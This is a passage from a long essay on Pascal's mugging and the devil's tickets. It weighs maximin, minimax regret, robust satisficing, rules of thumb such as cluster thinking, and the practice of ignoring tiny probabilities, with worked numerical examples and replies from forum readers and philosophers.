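Pascal should now refuse under both maximin and minimax regret. Refusing beats paying by 5 units, the mugger's fee, under maximin and by twice that under minimax regret. However large N is, the decision depends on the 5 units Pascal would lose by paying.

Such a small margin is easy to reverse. If the mugger raises his threat by 11 units while the imaginary punisher's stays the same, then under both rules Pascal should again pay. Pascal can respond by imagining a harsher punisher, but this returns them to the game in which whoever names the higher number wins, except that Pascal now makes up the punisher's threats himself.

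Maximin and minimax regret give every scenario on the list the same standing. Pascal therefore cannot dismiss the punisher as less credible than the mugger, who at least exists and has made a threat. That would be a judgement about relative probability, and he adopted these rules to avoid such judgements. A maximiser of expected value can say that the mugger's story is slightly more likely than the opposite one, though with N this large even a slight difference favours paying.

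Robust satisficing does no better here. If Pascal can accept a loss of 10 units, paying and refusing each have acceptable outcomes in two of the three scenarios. He could break the tie by splitting one scenario into two, even though his situation hasn't changed. For instance, he could distinguish a mugger who keeps his threat by magic from one who keeps it by running a simulation. Refusing would then fail in two of the four scenarios and paying in only one, so by this method he should pay. If he split the punisher's scenario instead, he should refuse.

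Planners have the same difficulty with maximin when the stakes are real. A commenter on *How to think about an uncertain future* cites Bostrom's claim that maximin implies we should all start partying as if there were no tomorrow, but thinks it might instead lead us to work on preventing futures worse than extinction. Who is right depends on which worst case one has in mind and whether anyone can do anything about it.

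### Leaving the mugger's story out

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, was the reader who told Hilton that some of his tools strengthen the case for paying. He wrote that paying "seems a lot more robust" unless one can reasonably rule out the mugger's story. The first table supports him, since paying is the only option that avoids disaster in both scenarios. The result changes only if there is an opposite mugger or the agent refuses to tolerate small losses.

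The best reply is that planners are supposed to consider only plausible futures. Robalino and Lempert searched for counterexamples only among combinations of parameters within the ranges they had set. They also excluded any future in which technology spread faster than a limit they had set above the historical rates. A planner could likewise exclude any future in which a stranger in an alley hands over 10¹⁸ happy days, since no stranger ever has. That leaves only the scenario in which the mugger is lying, where refusing is better, so Pascal should refuse under both maximin and minimax regret. Under robust satisficing, paying and refusing may still tie if he can afford the fee, but the method no longer favors paying.

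Ben-Haim gives this reply some support. He warns that a worst-case analysis that includes everything consistent with the laws of science may be "uselessly over conservative", and he leaves analysts to decide which worst cases are meaningful, using their knowledge and judgement. DiGiovanni himself accepted that ruling out the mugger in the literal thought experiment would not be obviously counterintuitive. He was concerned with more serious stories about extinction or vast future suffering, which did not seem to him absurd enough to be given zero probability.

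That concern is justified. A planner who excludes whatever has never happened will exclude the mugger, but also a nuclear war between great powers. To include the war but not the mugger, the planner has to judge that only the war is a serious possibility, which seems to mean just that the war is much more probable. Ben-Haim also concedes that when information is very scarce, it may be impossible to meaningfully distinguish an extreme possibility from a negligible one. Planners turned to robust methods to handle such cases.

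Leaving out the mugger's story seems sensible to me, and the experts Hilton consulted would surely have done the same. But Pascal keeps his wallet mainly because the story was left out, and the rule he then applies to the remaining scenarios adds little protection.

### Whether a measure of robustness hides a probability

Besides entering through the choice of scenarios, probabilities may also enter when the planner compares options. Robust satisficing requires the planner to say that an option is acceptable in more scenarios than its rivals, and Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether one can do this without treating the scenarios as equally likely.

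Mogensen and Thorstad take seriously the intuition behind robustness, that it seems unwise to stake everything on one guess about the probabilities. The philosopher John Broome advises governments facing climate change to make their best guesses about probabilities and then maximise expected value. But a policy that looks best on one guess may be catastrophic on others that fit the evidence equally well. Mogensen and Thorstad think the same intuition counts against rules that consider only the most pessimistic probabilities, because these give extreme views too much influence. Robust satisficing also takes moderate scenarios into account, but this doesn't protect Pascal from an extreme view when he can afford the fee. Paying and refusing are then both acceptable in all the moderate scenarios, so the extreme one still determines his choice.

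In 1972 the operations researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta measured the robustness of a first decision by the share of acceptable long-run outcomes that it keeps within reach. They noted that choosing by this measure is the same as maximising expected utility if every outcome is equally probable and utility is 1 for acceptable outcomes and 0 for the rest. In Pascal's three scenarios with the opposite mugger, refusing is acceptable in two, so its robustness score and its expected utility on those assumptions are both 2/3. A planner who uses this score has therefore given the honest mugger a probability of one third, even without mentioning probability.

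RDM researchers sometimes compare strategies across many probability distributions instead of across scenarios. They trace robust satisficing to a rule of this kind, Starr's *domain criterion* of 1966. Under this rule, a planner considers every possible assignment of probabilities, gives them equal weight and chooses the option that comes out best under the most assignments. The equal weighting appears to bring probabilities back one level up, as probabilities of probabilities.

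If so, an argument by the statistician Leonard Savage raises a problem for the planner. Suppose Pascal thinks the right credence in the mugger's honesty is equally likely to be 10⁻¹⁶ or 10⁻²⁰. Then his own credence should be the average, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. He has a precise credence after all, and can again multiply it by the payoff the mugger promises.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest an answer. Many philosophers who work on imprecise credences think that the evidence sometimes supports no precise number, even for an ideal reasoner, who should then hold a range of credences with no single correct number in it. If they are right, the share of the range that favours an option is not the probability that the option is best. Savage's argument then doesn't apply, because it requires credences about which number is right.

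Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure how persuasive this answer is, and they point out two weaknesses. First, RDM researchers often describe the probabilities as *unknown*, which suggests that there is a correct one that nobody has found. Second, the answer works only for ranges of probabilities. Planners more commonly count scenarios, exactly one of which is true. The count then behaves like a uniform probability distribution over ways the world could be, and Mogensen and Thorstad find the charge of smuggling harder to evade. The mugger is either honest or he isn't, so their answer doesn't help a Pascal who counts scenarios.

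Switching to a range of credences might help Pascal, but his decision would then depend on how he weights the range. Suppose his evidence allows any credence from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹², and the mugger threatens a loss of 10¹⁶ units. Paying has the higher expected value wherever the credence is above 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. If Pascal spreads his weight evenly over the credences themselves, more than 99.9 percent of the range favors paying, and under Starr's rule he should pay. If he spreads it evenly over the orders of magnitude, only about 41 percent does, and he should refuse. Either weighting could be defended as neutral. So even if the measure isn't a probability, it affects the decision as a probability would, and someone has to choose it.

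If the mugger raises the threat above 5 × 10²⁰ units before Pascal chooses, paying has the higher expected value on every credence in the range, so no weighting can favor refusing.

### Why settle for good enough

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why concern for robustness should lead anyone to settle for what is good enough. Starr's rule is robust too, but it counts the probability assignments on which an option is *best*. The most familiar defence of satisficing comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who described people searching through options one at a time and stopping at the first that meets their aspirations. Stopping there saves effort, but a planner using robust satisficing already has all the options in view, and Pascal has only two to compare.

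They find a better defence in voting theory. They treat each admissible probability assignment as a voter on a committee. Under Starr's rule, each voter names a single favourite, as in most political elections, and the option with the most votes wins. Robust satisficing resembles *approval voting*, in which each voter approves every option they find acceptable and the option with the most approvals wins.

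They argue that approval voting avoids splitting the vote. Suppose that 60 percent of voters prefer a combined climate policy and 40 percent prefer a tax alone. The combined policy wins. But if the ballot lists two versions of the combined policy, one with a more generous subsidy, and the 60 percent divide evenly between them, the tax wins with 40 percent, although most voters still like it less. Under approval voting, most people who accept one version will also accept the other, so adding a second version does not make the tax win.

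This matters for planners because they can always divide a policy into different ways of carrying it out. If 60 percent of Pascal's committee favoured paying, he could still refuse under Starr's rule by listing payment in coins and payment in notes as separate options, but the way the options are listed would be a poor reason to refuse.

Mogensen and Thorstad argue that this protection requires the standard for "good enough" to be a fixed level that does not change with the options available. A standard based on regret does change with them. Suppose again that Pascal accepts any regret of up to 10 units. Paying 5 is acceptable whether or not the mugger is honest, while refusing is acceptable only if he is dishonest, so Pascal should pay. The mugger then also offers ten times the reward for 50 units. If he is honest, paying only 5 now falls short of the best available result by about 9N, which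 is too much regret. Each of the three options is now acceptable in only one scenario, so Pascal has lost his clear reason to pay because of a second offer that he need not accept.

Mogensen and Thorstad give a further reason for a fixed standard when the danger is a global catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable, we would call it a catastrophe even if we learned that nothing could have prevented it. The outcome would be just as terrible, even though no option would involve any regret.

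A fixed standard set at the level of catastrophe seems the most attractive form of robust satisficing, but it favors paying a mugger who makes threats. Losing N units is a catastrophe and losing five is not, so paying meets the standard in every scenario, while refusing fails if the threat is real. In the offer version, neither option can lead to a catastrophe, so both always meet the standard. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that a planner could settle such ties on other grounds, for instance by dropping any option that another beats in some scenarios and matches in the rest. That rule eliminates neither option here, because refusing is better if the mugger is lying and paying is better if he is honest, so Pascal still needs another way to decide.

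They draw no firm conclusion about robust satisficing. They think the strongest obstacle is that approval voting may be better than the one-favourite method but worse than some other voting method that needs no standard of acceptability. The case for robust satisficing is even weaker in a straight choice between paying and refusing, because there are no votes to split unless somebody divides one of the options.

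### When nobody disputes the odds

All of these methods are for people who lack reliable probabilities. Lempert and colleagues, as quoted by Mogensen and Thorstad, hold that when risks are well defined, analysts should use Bayesian decision analysis to look for the optimal strategy, which means maximising expected utility. The devil's tickets are as well defined as a risk can be, so a planner who followed this advice would tell the person on her deathbed to maximise expected utility. If every extra year counts equally for her, that means accepting all 50,000 swaps.

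She could ignore the advice and apply robust satisficing anyway, by choosing the ticket with the best chance of giving her enough. If a thousand years would be enough, she accepts three swaps and then stops, with a 99.7 percent chance of getting those years. This looks much more sensible, but it is the same as maximising expected utility when a thousand years or more has a utility of 1 and anything less has a utility of 0. She is again relying on a limit on utility, and it is a crude one, because she has to treat 999 years of happy life as no better than dying tonight.

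## Whether rules of thumb justify refusing

Most people would refuse a stranger like Pascal's mugger by following a rule of thumb, such as never giving money to anyone who claims to be a wizard, rather than by listing scenarios or measuring regret. *Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen 2020) describes such rules, or *heuristics*, as using only part of the available information and processing it in a simple way. A sensible heuristic will probably stop Pascal from handing over his wallet. It is less clear whether any heuristic gives him a reason to think he is right to refuse, or helps with the devil's tickets.

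### Overruling an absurd conclusion

Hilton compares the mugger's argument to a proof that 1 + 1 = 3. People reject such a proof even if they cannot find the mistake, and he thinks most people treat the mugger roughly the same way. This is a respectable way to reason. The mugger's conclusion follows only if Pascal has the right credence, the value of happy days has no upper limit, and the right choice is the one with the highest expected value. Pascal may be more certain that he should keep his wallet than that all three are true. If so, he should infer that at least one of them is false.

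In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky wondered whether he had an instinct to resist arguments "anyone could make", and thought he might have an answer if he could formalise whatever made him reluctant to pay. Any stranger could recite the mugger's speech, so Pascal learns very little about this one from hearing it. But the expected value calculation needs only a credence above zero in the mugger's claim, and Pascal can have that without learning much from the speech.

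Arithmetic is also much easier to check. Anyone can count two apples, but there is no way to observe what usually happens to people who turn down an honest Operator of the Seventh Dimension. DiGiovanni pointed out another difference, in the harm from being wrong. He would give a tiny credence even to mathematical absurdities, but saw no great harm in acting as if 1 + 1 = 2 in a world where the answer was really 3. If common sense is wrong about the mugger, the harm could be as large as the mugger says.

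Common sense may well be wrong here, as DiGiovanni warned Hilton, since most people probably feel much the same about a promise of 10¹⁵ happy days as about one of 10³⁰. They learned to ignore strangers' promises when the stakes were ordinary and ignoring them was right by anyone's calculation, and the habit may have carried over to enormous stakes. This weakens the intuition that Pascal should refuse, but it equally weakens the intuition that the quadrillionth happy day is worth as much as the first, which the mugger's argument depends on.

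Common sense gives conflicting judgements about the devil's tickets. Holding the fifty-thousandth ticket seems unreasonable, but every swap that leads to it seems reasonable. Someone who trusts common sense over any argument still has to decide which of these judgements to give up.

### Arguments that work equally well in reverse

In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?*, Sanjay proposes a more exact rule. He suggests ignoring any reasoning that supports two incompatible actions equally well. Pascal can imagine an "anti-mugger" who will reward him with 100 quadrillion units if he refuses to pay, and Sanjay sees no reason to take the mugger more seriously just because he is physically present.

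He applies the same test to a story about goblins who will keep everyone alive and suffering for a googolplex of years unless you donate 90 percent of your income to Sanjay. As far as anyone can tell, the donation is as likely to attract the goblins as to keep them away, so you can ignore the story.

Another of his examples shows how the test can go wrong. A prophet with a perfect record predicts that her country will probably explode. If everyone stamps the correct foot at the same moment, they will save the country, and if they stamp the wrong one, they will destroy it at once, but nobody knows which foot is correct. Sanjay concludes that people should ignore a campaign for stamping the left foot. One of his readers objected that if the country is 80 percent likely to explode anyway, stamping either foot would lower the risk to 50 percent. The arguments for the left and right foot balance,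 but stamping either one is better than doing nothing. Sanjay replied that he could no longer remember his reasoning.

The main objection, raised by one reader, is that the same reasoning applies to Pascal's mugger as to an ordinary robber. If a man with a gun demands your wallet, he might be planning to shoot you only if you hand it over, but he is much more likely to be planning to shoot you only if you refuse, so you should comply. Another reader noted that some philosophers treat testimony as a basic source of evidence, so that a person's saying something is always at least a slight reason to believe it. Even if these philosophers are almost certainly wrong, Pascal cannot be completely sure they are, so he should find the mugger slightly more believable than an anti-mugger he has just made up.

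A slight difference in credence is enough to favor paying. Suppose Pascal's credence in the mugger's promise is 10⁻¹⁶ and his credence in an equally generous anti-mugger is one percent lower. The difference is 10⁻¹⁸, so if both rewards are 10²⁰ happy days, the expected value of paying is 100 happy days higher than that of refusing, before subtracting the value of the wallet.

Yudkowsky's readers disagreed about whether the mugger's word counts in his favour. One said that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Another answered that the mugger claims not to be an ordinary person, so facts about people may not apply to him, and if that claim is false he has begun with an outrageous lie for profit. This reply seems a good reason to give his word very little weight, but not to give it no weight at all. Thorstad and Mogensen make a similar point about the distant effects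 of everyday choices. It is plausible that the possible good and bad effects balance exactly when one has no evidence at all, as when helping an elderly woman across the street might either cause or prevent the birth of a future dictator. Usually, though, people can think of many considerations on each side, and it would be a striking coincidence if these cancelled exactly.

Sanjay replied that since he invents the anti-mugger, he can make the anti-mugger's reward large enough to outweigh any difference in credence. But he could defeat every other expected value calculation the same way. If you work out that you should give to an animal charity, he can imagine a demon who will torture everyone on earth if you do, and make the torture as bad as he needs. The reader who gave this example said that you could then never justify anything by expected value.

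Hiller and Hasan have a more careful version, which they call a "many muggers" response and compare to the "many gods" objection to Pascal's Wager. Pascal can consider all the other strange benefactors he might meet or please by refusing, rather than inventing one opponent with a conveniently large reward. The combined chance that they would reward him might well match the chance that the mugger would. But Pascal has to compare his credences to decide whether it does, and the reversal test was supposed to make that comparison unnecessary.

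Another reader defended refusing on the grounds that paying costs more as the promise grows. If magic on that scale is possible, Pascal may need his money for a real wizard later, and this mugger is probably not the best person to give it to. The critic then changed the story so that the money could buy only fancy cars, clothes and houses. When pressed further, the defender listed many conditions, including no opportunity costs and no doubt about the odds. If all of them held, he said, he would probably take a one-in-10-billion chance of 10¹⁵ units over one unit for certain. Sanjay would also take the long shot if the stated odds were true. So neither of them gives the person on her deathbed a reason to refuse the devil's last ticket.

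### Never paying people who make such claims

A reader of *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* warned that if Pascal pays once, anyone in the world could use the same argument to take $10 from him as often as they liked. Another reader calculated that someone who owned all the money in the world, and spent it $10 at a time on one-in-a-quadrillion chances of a reward, would be 94 percent likely to run out before winning anything.

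The post itself proposes ignoring all blackmail and accepting only trades that benefit both sides. It says this policy makes the threat version disappear, because a person who makes threats for money has no reason to threaten someone who never pays. This works if every mugger who could carry out the threat knows about the policy and responds to it. But suppose one in a million of them would threaten Pascal anyway. With a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ and a threat of 10³⁰ units, the policy lowers his expected loss from 10¹⁴ units to 10⁸, still far more than the 5 units he would lose by paying.

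Even if never paying were a perfect policy, each refusal might not be right. Thorstad and Mogensen recall a case that the philosopher Derek Parfit called Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery. A man breaks into your house and threatens to kill your children unless you open the safe. If you could make yourself temporarily mad, his threats would be useless, and he would not need to kill you to stop you writing down his car's number. It would be rational to make yourself mad, but that would not make the things you did while mad rational. Likewise, Pascal could have excellent reasons to become someone who never pays and still be wrong, by his own standard, to refuse when a mugger threatens him anyway.

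The policy gives no reason to refuse Bostrom's mugger, because it allows trades like his, in which both sides would gain if he kept his word. Planning in advance does not help either. Russell's Pascal considers binding himself to a plan before he meets the next mugger, but if he expects to assess the evidence correctly, the plan with the highest expected utility is to accept every offer whose reward, multiplied by his credence that the mugger will pay, exceeds the value of the wallet.

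Sometimes there is nobody to deter. A reader of the same post asked why Pascal should wait for a mugger, when the next rock he sees might be an all-powerful alien with demands of its own. If Pascal is vulnerable to the mugger, the reader wrote, he has "already been mugged by" his own decision theory. Another reader imagined "Pascal's Reformed Mugger", who offers any amount of utility you ask for and wants nothing in return. Refusing to reward muggers doesn't help you decide how much to ask for. Similarly, the buyer's reputation doesn't change the odds on the devil's tickets.

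### Preparing for wizards in general

Hilton's suggestion of investing in general protection against wizards draws on a practice of risk managers that he describes in *How to think about an uncertain future*. They list the worst cases twice, first assuming that the firm does nothing and then assuming that it has prepared. The second list shows how much damage would remain, and so whether further preparation is worth the cost. Pascal's two lists would be the same, because no known precaution makes anyone less vulnerable to magic.

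Hilton prefers general protection because an uncertain danger rarely takes the exact form anyone has described. That is a good reason to distrust detailed forecasts, but the mugger is telling Pascal his own plans, and he can make the threat as general as "Pay me or I will cause some vast harm by some means."

General protection against wizards may not be better value than paying the mugger. Suppose that this mugger accounts for a thousandth of all the danger from wizards, and that paying would remove his share completely. Five units spent on general protection would do more good only if they removed more than a thousandth of the total danger. It is hard to see how Pascal could know that they would, and the mugger can increase his own share by making a larger threat. Even if general protection is the better investment, Pascal still gives up his money, though to someone else.

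A reader of *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* made a similar argument about the offer version, suggesting that the real issue is whether the universe is much bigger than we think. If it is, one should explore it rather than rely on a stranger who claims to know how to exploit it. Another reader replied that this is a reason to explore, but not to reject the mugger's offer. In the case of the devil's tickets, the person on her deathbed has only tonight and one seller, so the advice to prepare broadly doesn't help her decide which ticket to hold.

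### Limiting the weight of any one argument

Karnofsky developed the most promising of these rules in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). *Sequence thinking* means putting one's best guesses into a single model of the world and accepting its conclusion. *Cluster thinking* means looking at a decision from several perspectives and limiting how much weight each can have. The limit depends on how robust the perspective is, which means roughly how likely its conclusion is to survive more information and a better model.

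He illustrates the difference with two charities, one that vaccinates children against rotavirus and one that does research towards colonising space. A sequence thinker cuts the estimate for the space charity by 95 percent because it is speculative, then by 75, 80 and 95 percent for other reasons, and halves the vaccination estimate twice. The space estimate falls to an eight-thousandth of its original value and the vaccination estimate to a quarter, so the space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high. A cluster thinker counts the calculation as one point in favour of the space charity but gives it little weight, and prefers vaccination because of expert opinion and the better record of such charities. The cluster thinker gives an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another no more weight than an argument that it is 10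 times as promising.

Pascal's expected value calculation supports paying, while his friends' advice, the usual results of trusting strangers and the oddness of the request all support refusing. The calculation is by far the least robust of these, so he refuses, and the mugger gains nothing by promising more happy days. The same reasoning protects Pascal from threats. He doesn't have to treat the mugger's story as impossible or lower his credence in it, because the reasoning limits how much the calculation can influence his decision.

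Karnofsky's best argument for relying on rules of thumb concerns people who know their judgement is impaired. Suppose a drunk person calculates that jumping from a height has a high expected value. They could reduce their estimate to allow for being drunk, but they would choose the size of the reduction with the same impaired mind. A fixed limit on the weight given to strange arguments is safer. He also points to forecasting systems, which tend to combine several models so that no single one dominates. If one model gave an answer 10¹⁰ times larger than the rest, a programmer would suspect a coding error.

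But a limit that blocks the mugger's argument can also block good ones. Robert Wiblin, commenting on the post, imagined a space charity that already scores the maximum five out of five for potential impact but still loses to a charity that helps people on earth. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger than anyone thought. The score cannot rise, so the decision stays the same. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but that its failures are concentrated in the cases that matter most. Karnofsky disagreed, because he thought an ideal reasoner who maximised expected value might also leave the decision unchanged.

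Beckstead, who later devised the devil's tickets with Thomas, raised a related worry about cases where politeness, custom and company policy all favour doing something, but you can imagine it causing a nuclear meltdown. He wanted a method that would let the risk of meltdown outweigh the other considerations even though it is uncertain, because it matters much more. Karnofsky answered that only extraordinarily uncertain arguments must count for little, and that moderately certain ones can count for a lot if the stakes are high. This seems right, but applying the rule then requires judging how uncertain the mugger's story is compared with the meltdown, which is much like judging how probable the story is.

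Karnofsky also published a formal model in which limits of this kind emerge from combining several estimates. Owen Cotton-Barratt noticed that its worked example gave medians and called them expected values. The difference matters for the mugging because the median result of paying is losing the money, and the mugger relies on the average. Karnofsky then supplied the averages, which were about 156 billion for the most optimistic model and about 5,300 for the combined model, so the limit held in this example. But Cotton-Barratt pointed out that if the probabilities of extreme values fall slowly enough, adding a very vague model can raise the combined average as far as one likes. Karnofsky agreed that such cases exist. He and his colleagues may have a good procedure, but the model doesn't prove that expected value itself requires the limit.

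The limit also isn't meant for gambles with reliable odds. According to GiveWell's post, the two styles of thinking agree when an expected value calculation is robust enough. Nobody disputes the devil's odds, so a cluster thinker who values every extra year equally has no obvious reason to stop swapping.

### When ignoring information helps

Thorstad and Mogensen provide a more general defence of simple rules. One advantage of such rules is that they save effort, since nobody should spend years modelling the distant future before deciding when to get out of bed. Pascal can't justify refusing on this ground, because the mugger's calculation is a single multiplication that the mugger has already done for him.

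Their other argument is that ignoring information can make predictions more accurate. If you recognise only one of the two players in a tennis match, you will do quite well by predicting that this player will win. Statisticians explain such results by dividing a model's expected error into three parts:

expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

The irreducible error comes from noise in the data. Bias is a model's tendency to be wrong in the same direction, and variance is how much its predictions change when someone fits it to different data. A model that predicts how many miles a car will last from its make and design may have a bias of 3 and a variance of 4, which add 13 (3² + 4) to the error. If you include everything you know, down to the driver's weight, the bias may fall to 1, but the variance may rise to 25 because the model now fits coincidences in the data. The extra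 information then makes the predictions worse, since bias and variance now add 26 (1² + 25) to the error.

Pascal might predict better by ignoring his estimate of the mugger's honesty, which has enormous variance, but better predictions don't always lead to better decisions. Suppose the true expected value of paying is 100 wallets, and Pascal's calculations of it are right on average but have a standard deviation of 300. Their expected squared error is 300², or 90,000. If he always puts the value at zero, his squared error is 100², or 10,000. The simple rule is nine times as accurate by this measure, but he would refuse every time if he followed it, whereas an agent who maximises expected value should pay every time.

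A track record could show that a rule leads to good decisions as well as accurate predictions. People who ignore self-proclaimed wizards have done very well so far, but as far as anyone knows, all those wizards were lying, and the mugger's argument concerns one who isn't. Thorstad and Mogensen acknowledge the same limitation in their own subject. The standard methods for measuring bias and variance require observations of whatever one is predicting, and nobody has observed the long-term effects of getting up early. They fairly treat this as a reason not to trust complicated models, but nobody has tested the simple rules on those effects either.

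The forum post *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?* raises this objection against Karnofsky and against Thorstad and Mogensen. Karnofsky had argued that following ordinary morality often has unexpected good results. The post questions why a rule that works well despite surprises on a local scale should work equally well on the scale of the distant future. It also calls the argument from bias and variance irrelevant when the real problem is a wrong model. This is slightly overstated, because a model that leaves out something crucial has a large bias, and the formula includes bias. But nobody can measure that bias without having seen cases where the missing factor made a difference.

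Thorstad and Mogensen recommend simple rules only for some decisions. They think someone giving away a billion dollars should gather substantial evidence and build detailed models, while someone with $500 should do less or let a larger organisation decide. Their advice for Pascal therefore depends on what is at stake. He should refuse quickly if it is only his wallet but think harder if it is 10¹⁸ happy days, and he can't tell which is at stake without first deciding how seriously to take the mugger.

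The table gives the result of each rule for someone who puts no limit on the value of happy days.

| Rule of thumb | Threat | Offer | Devil's tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrule absurd conclusions | Refuse | Refuse | Reject the last ticket, but accept each swap |
| Ignore arguments that work equally well in reverse | Refuse only if the opposite story balances the threat | Refuse only if the opposite story balances the offer | No reason to refuse |
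| Never reward threats | Refuse, if real threateners respond to the policy | No reason to refuse | No reason to refuse |
| Prepare for broad classes of danger | Perhaps spend the money on general protection | Perhaps spend the money on exploration | No advice |
| Limit the weight of uncertain arguments | Refuse | Refuse | No reason to refuse |

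## Whether ignoring tiny probabilities works as a rule

Karnofsky's limit on uncertain arguments works against the mugger but not the devil, because nobody doubts the devil's odds. A blunter rule, *Nicolausian discounting*, applies to both by treating small enough probabilities as zero before calculating expected value. It lets Pascal refuse without limiting the value of happy days.

### Three centuries of thresholds

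The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring tiny probabilities because of a coin game, now known as the St. Petersburg game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if heads comes up on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected value (1/2 × $2, 1/4 × $4, 1/8 × $8), so the total is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. Bernoulli wrote in a 1714 letter, quoted by Beckstead and Thomas, that very improbable cases "must be neglected and assumed to be zero".

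Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, reports several suggestions for the threshold below which probabilities should be ignored. The naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000 because it was the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, which reasonable people ignore. Condorcet, another eighteenth-century writer, chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the chances of dying within a day for a man of 47 and a man of 37, which he thought would worry nobody. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who revived the rule in 2019 and named it after Bernoulli, sets the threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The table shows how each threshold affects someone who otherwise maximises expected value.

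| Threshold | Value of the coin game | Pascal's credence of 10⁻¹⁶ | Devil's swaps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | About $13 | Ignored | 9,205 |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | About $17 | Ignored | 11,876 |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | About $50 | Ignored | 35,214 |

All three thresholds protect Pascal from threats as well as offers, whatever number the mugger names. They protect the person on her deathbed much less. She stops before the fifty-thousandth ticket, but under Monton's threshold her chance of living past tonight has by then fallen to 1 in 2 quadrillion.

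Monton thinks people ought to ignore tiny probabilities, and that each person may set their own threshold, within reason. Nicholas Smith, who defended the rule in 2014, thinks ignoring them is rationally permissible but not required, and that the threshold may differ between situations. Smith wanted the rule partly to give the Pasadena game an expected value.

Beckstead and Thomas object that no threshold rules out all and only the objectionable long shots. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, the agent would give up any certain good for a 1.1-in-100,000 chance of a large enough prize, which hardly seems wiser than doing so for a 1-in-100,000 chance. They mention the possible reply that the threshold could be vague, since it is also vague which long shots are objectionable. This makes the choice of an exact figure less of a problem, but the agent still has to accept some very long shots.

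### Once in a lifetime

In a blog post, *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, Kaj Sotala proposes a threshold determined by the agent's own situation, which would make it look less arbitrary. Sotala argues that following expected value makes sense because the average result over many similar bets will probably come close to it. Suppose someone offers to create 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives, and you think there is a 10⁻²¹ chance that they will. If you accepted such a deal every second for 60 years, you would make about 1.9 billion deals, and the probability that none of them led to the lives being created would still be 0.999999999998.

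Sotala therefore suggests multiplying the probability by the number of such deals you could make in your life. If the answer is less than one, ignore the deal. In one example, an agent has 1,000 units of time and three possible actions:

- Action A takes 1 unit of time, pays off one time in 3 and has an expected utility of 2. Repeating it pays off about 333 times, for a total of 2,000.
- Action B takes 3 units and has an unimaginably large expected utility, but pays off one time in 100 trillion. The agent should expect about 0.000000000003 successes, so B counts for nothing.
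- Action C takes 5 units, pays off one time in 100 and has an expected utility of 20. Repeating it pays off twice, for a total of 4,000, so the agent chooses C.

Kosonen has a story that supports Sotala's doubt about the long run. Every fifty years, Satan offers Pascal a coin toss. Heads brings bliss to an enormous number of planets, and tails brings fifty years of agony to everyone on Earth. The coin is so biased that the chance of even one head in 20 million tosses is one in a googolplex, but the prize is so large that accepting still has the higher expected value. Pascal accepts every time, and humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years. Refusing is overwhelmingly likely to be the better policy, so the argument from long-run averages cannot show that one should always maximise expected value.

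But there is another argument for expected utility theory. Many decision theorists derive it from axioms about consistent preferences, which don't depend on how often anyone bets. Sotala removes one reason for counting tiny probabilities, but still needs a reason to ignore them.

The threshold also depends on whose lifetime one uses to set it. Sotala notes that a gamble may be bad for one person but a good strategy for that person's genes, because someone else who carries them may win. A threshold set for the whole species would be billions of times lower than one set for a single life.

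Sotala concedes that the threshold of one expected success is probably too high, since it would imply not wearing a seat belt, as most people will never have an accident in which the belt matters. One could lower the threshold to, say, a hundredth, but a reader replied that this just defines the mugging away. The same reader pointed out that, under the rule, a person who lives for 80 years should ignore an almost infinitely bad event that happens every 80.01 years, but devote their life to preventing it if it happens every 79.99 years. Another reader considered phasing the discount in gradually, then realised that for a harm this large it would only move the jump from once in 80 years to perhaps once in 8,000, and suspected that the remedy had to be something like bounded utility.

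### Small risks that add up

Seat belts are a problem for any threshold that is high enough to matter in daily life. Suppose that driving without one adds a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury per trip. Over 50,000 trips, the chance of at least one such injury is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9 percent.

Buffon and Condorcet would ignore the risk on every trip. One of Sotala's readers proposed an "Inverse Lottery" to profit from people who ignore such risks. Each of 10,000 ticket holders receives $1, except one, chosen at random, who must pay $20,000. Anyone who ignores a one-in-10,000 chance will take a ticket, and the organiser makes $10,001.

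Yoaav Isaacs made the best-known objection of this kind in a 2016 paper arguing that we cannot rationally neglect probabilities. As Kaczmarek summarises it, people who ignore small enough probabilities will accept arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily little reward. They will also pass up long shots that are worth taking.

According to Kosonen, Smith and Monton replied that people should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. This is the best reply available. A driver who considers all 50,000 trips together finds a 4.9 percent risk, which is above anyone's threshold, and wears a seat belt every time. Pascal can consider all the muggers he will ever meet and still ignore them, because a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ multiplied by any realistic number of muggers is still tiny.

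But somebody has to decide which choices are similar. A reader of Sotala's post imagined that eating badly adds a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million diseases. Each risk is negligible on its own, but if the risks are independent, the chance of getting at least one of the diseases is 63 percent. Whether a person ignores the danger would then depend on how they classify diseases, which seems a poor basis for deciding what to eat.

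A threshold as low as Monton's avoids most of this, since no driver makes 2 quadrillion trips, but the risks can still accumulate across people. In one of Kosonen's cases, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is small enough to ignore, so a discounter would judge the shot good for every person there. But the bullet will very probably hit somebody. In another case, an asteroid is approaching and many defence systems could fire at it. Each has a tiny chance of success, and together they would almost certainly stop it, but nobody fires if every operator ignores their own tiny chance.

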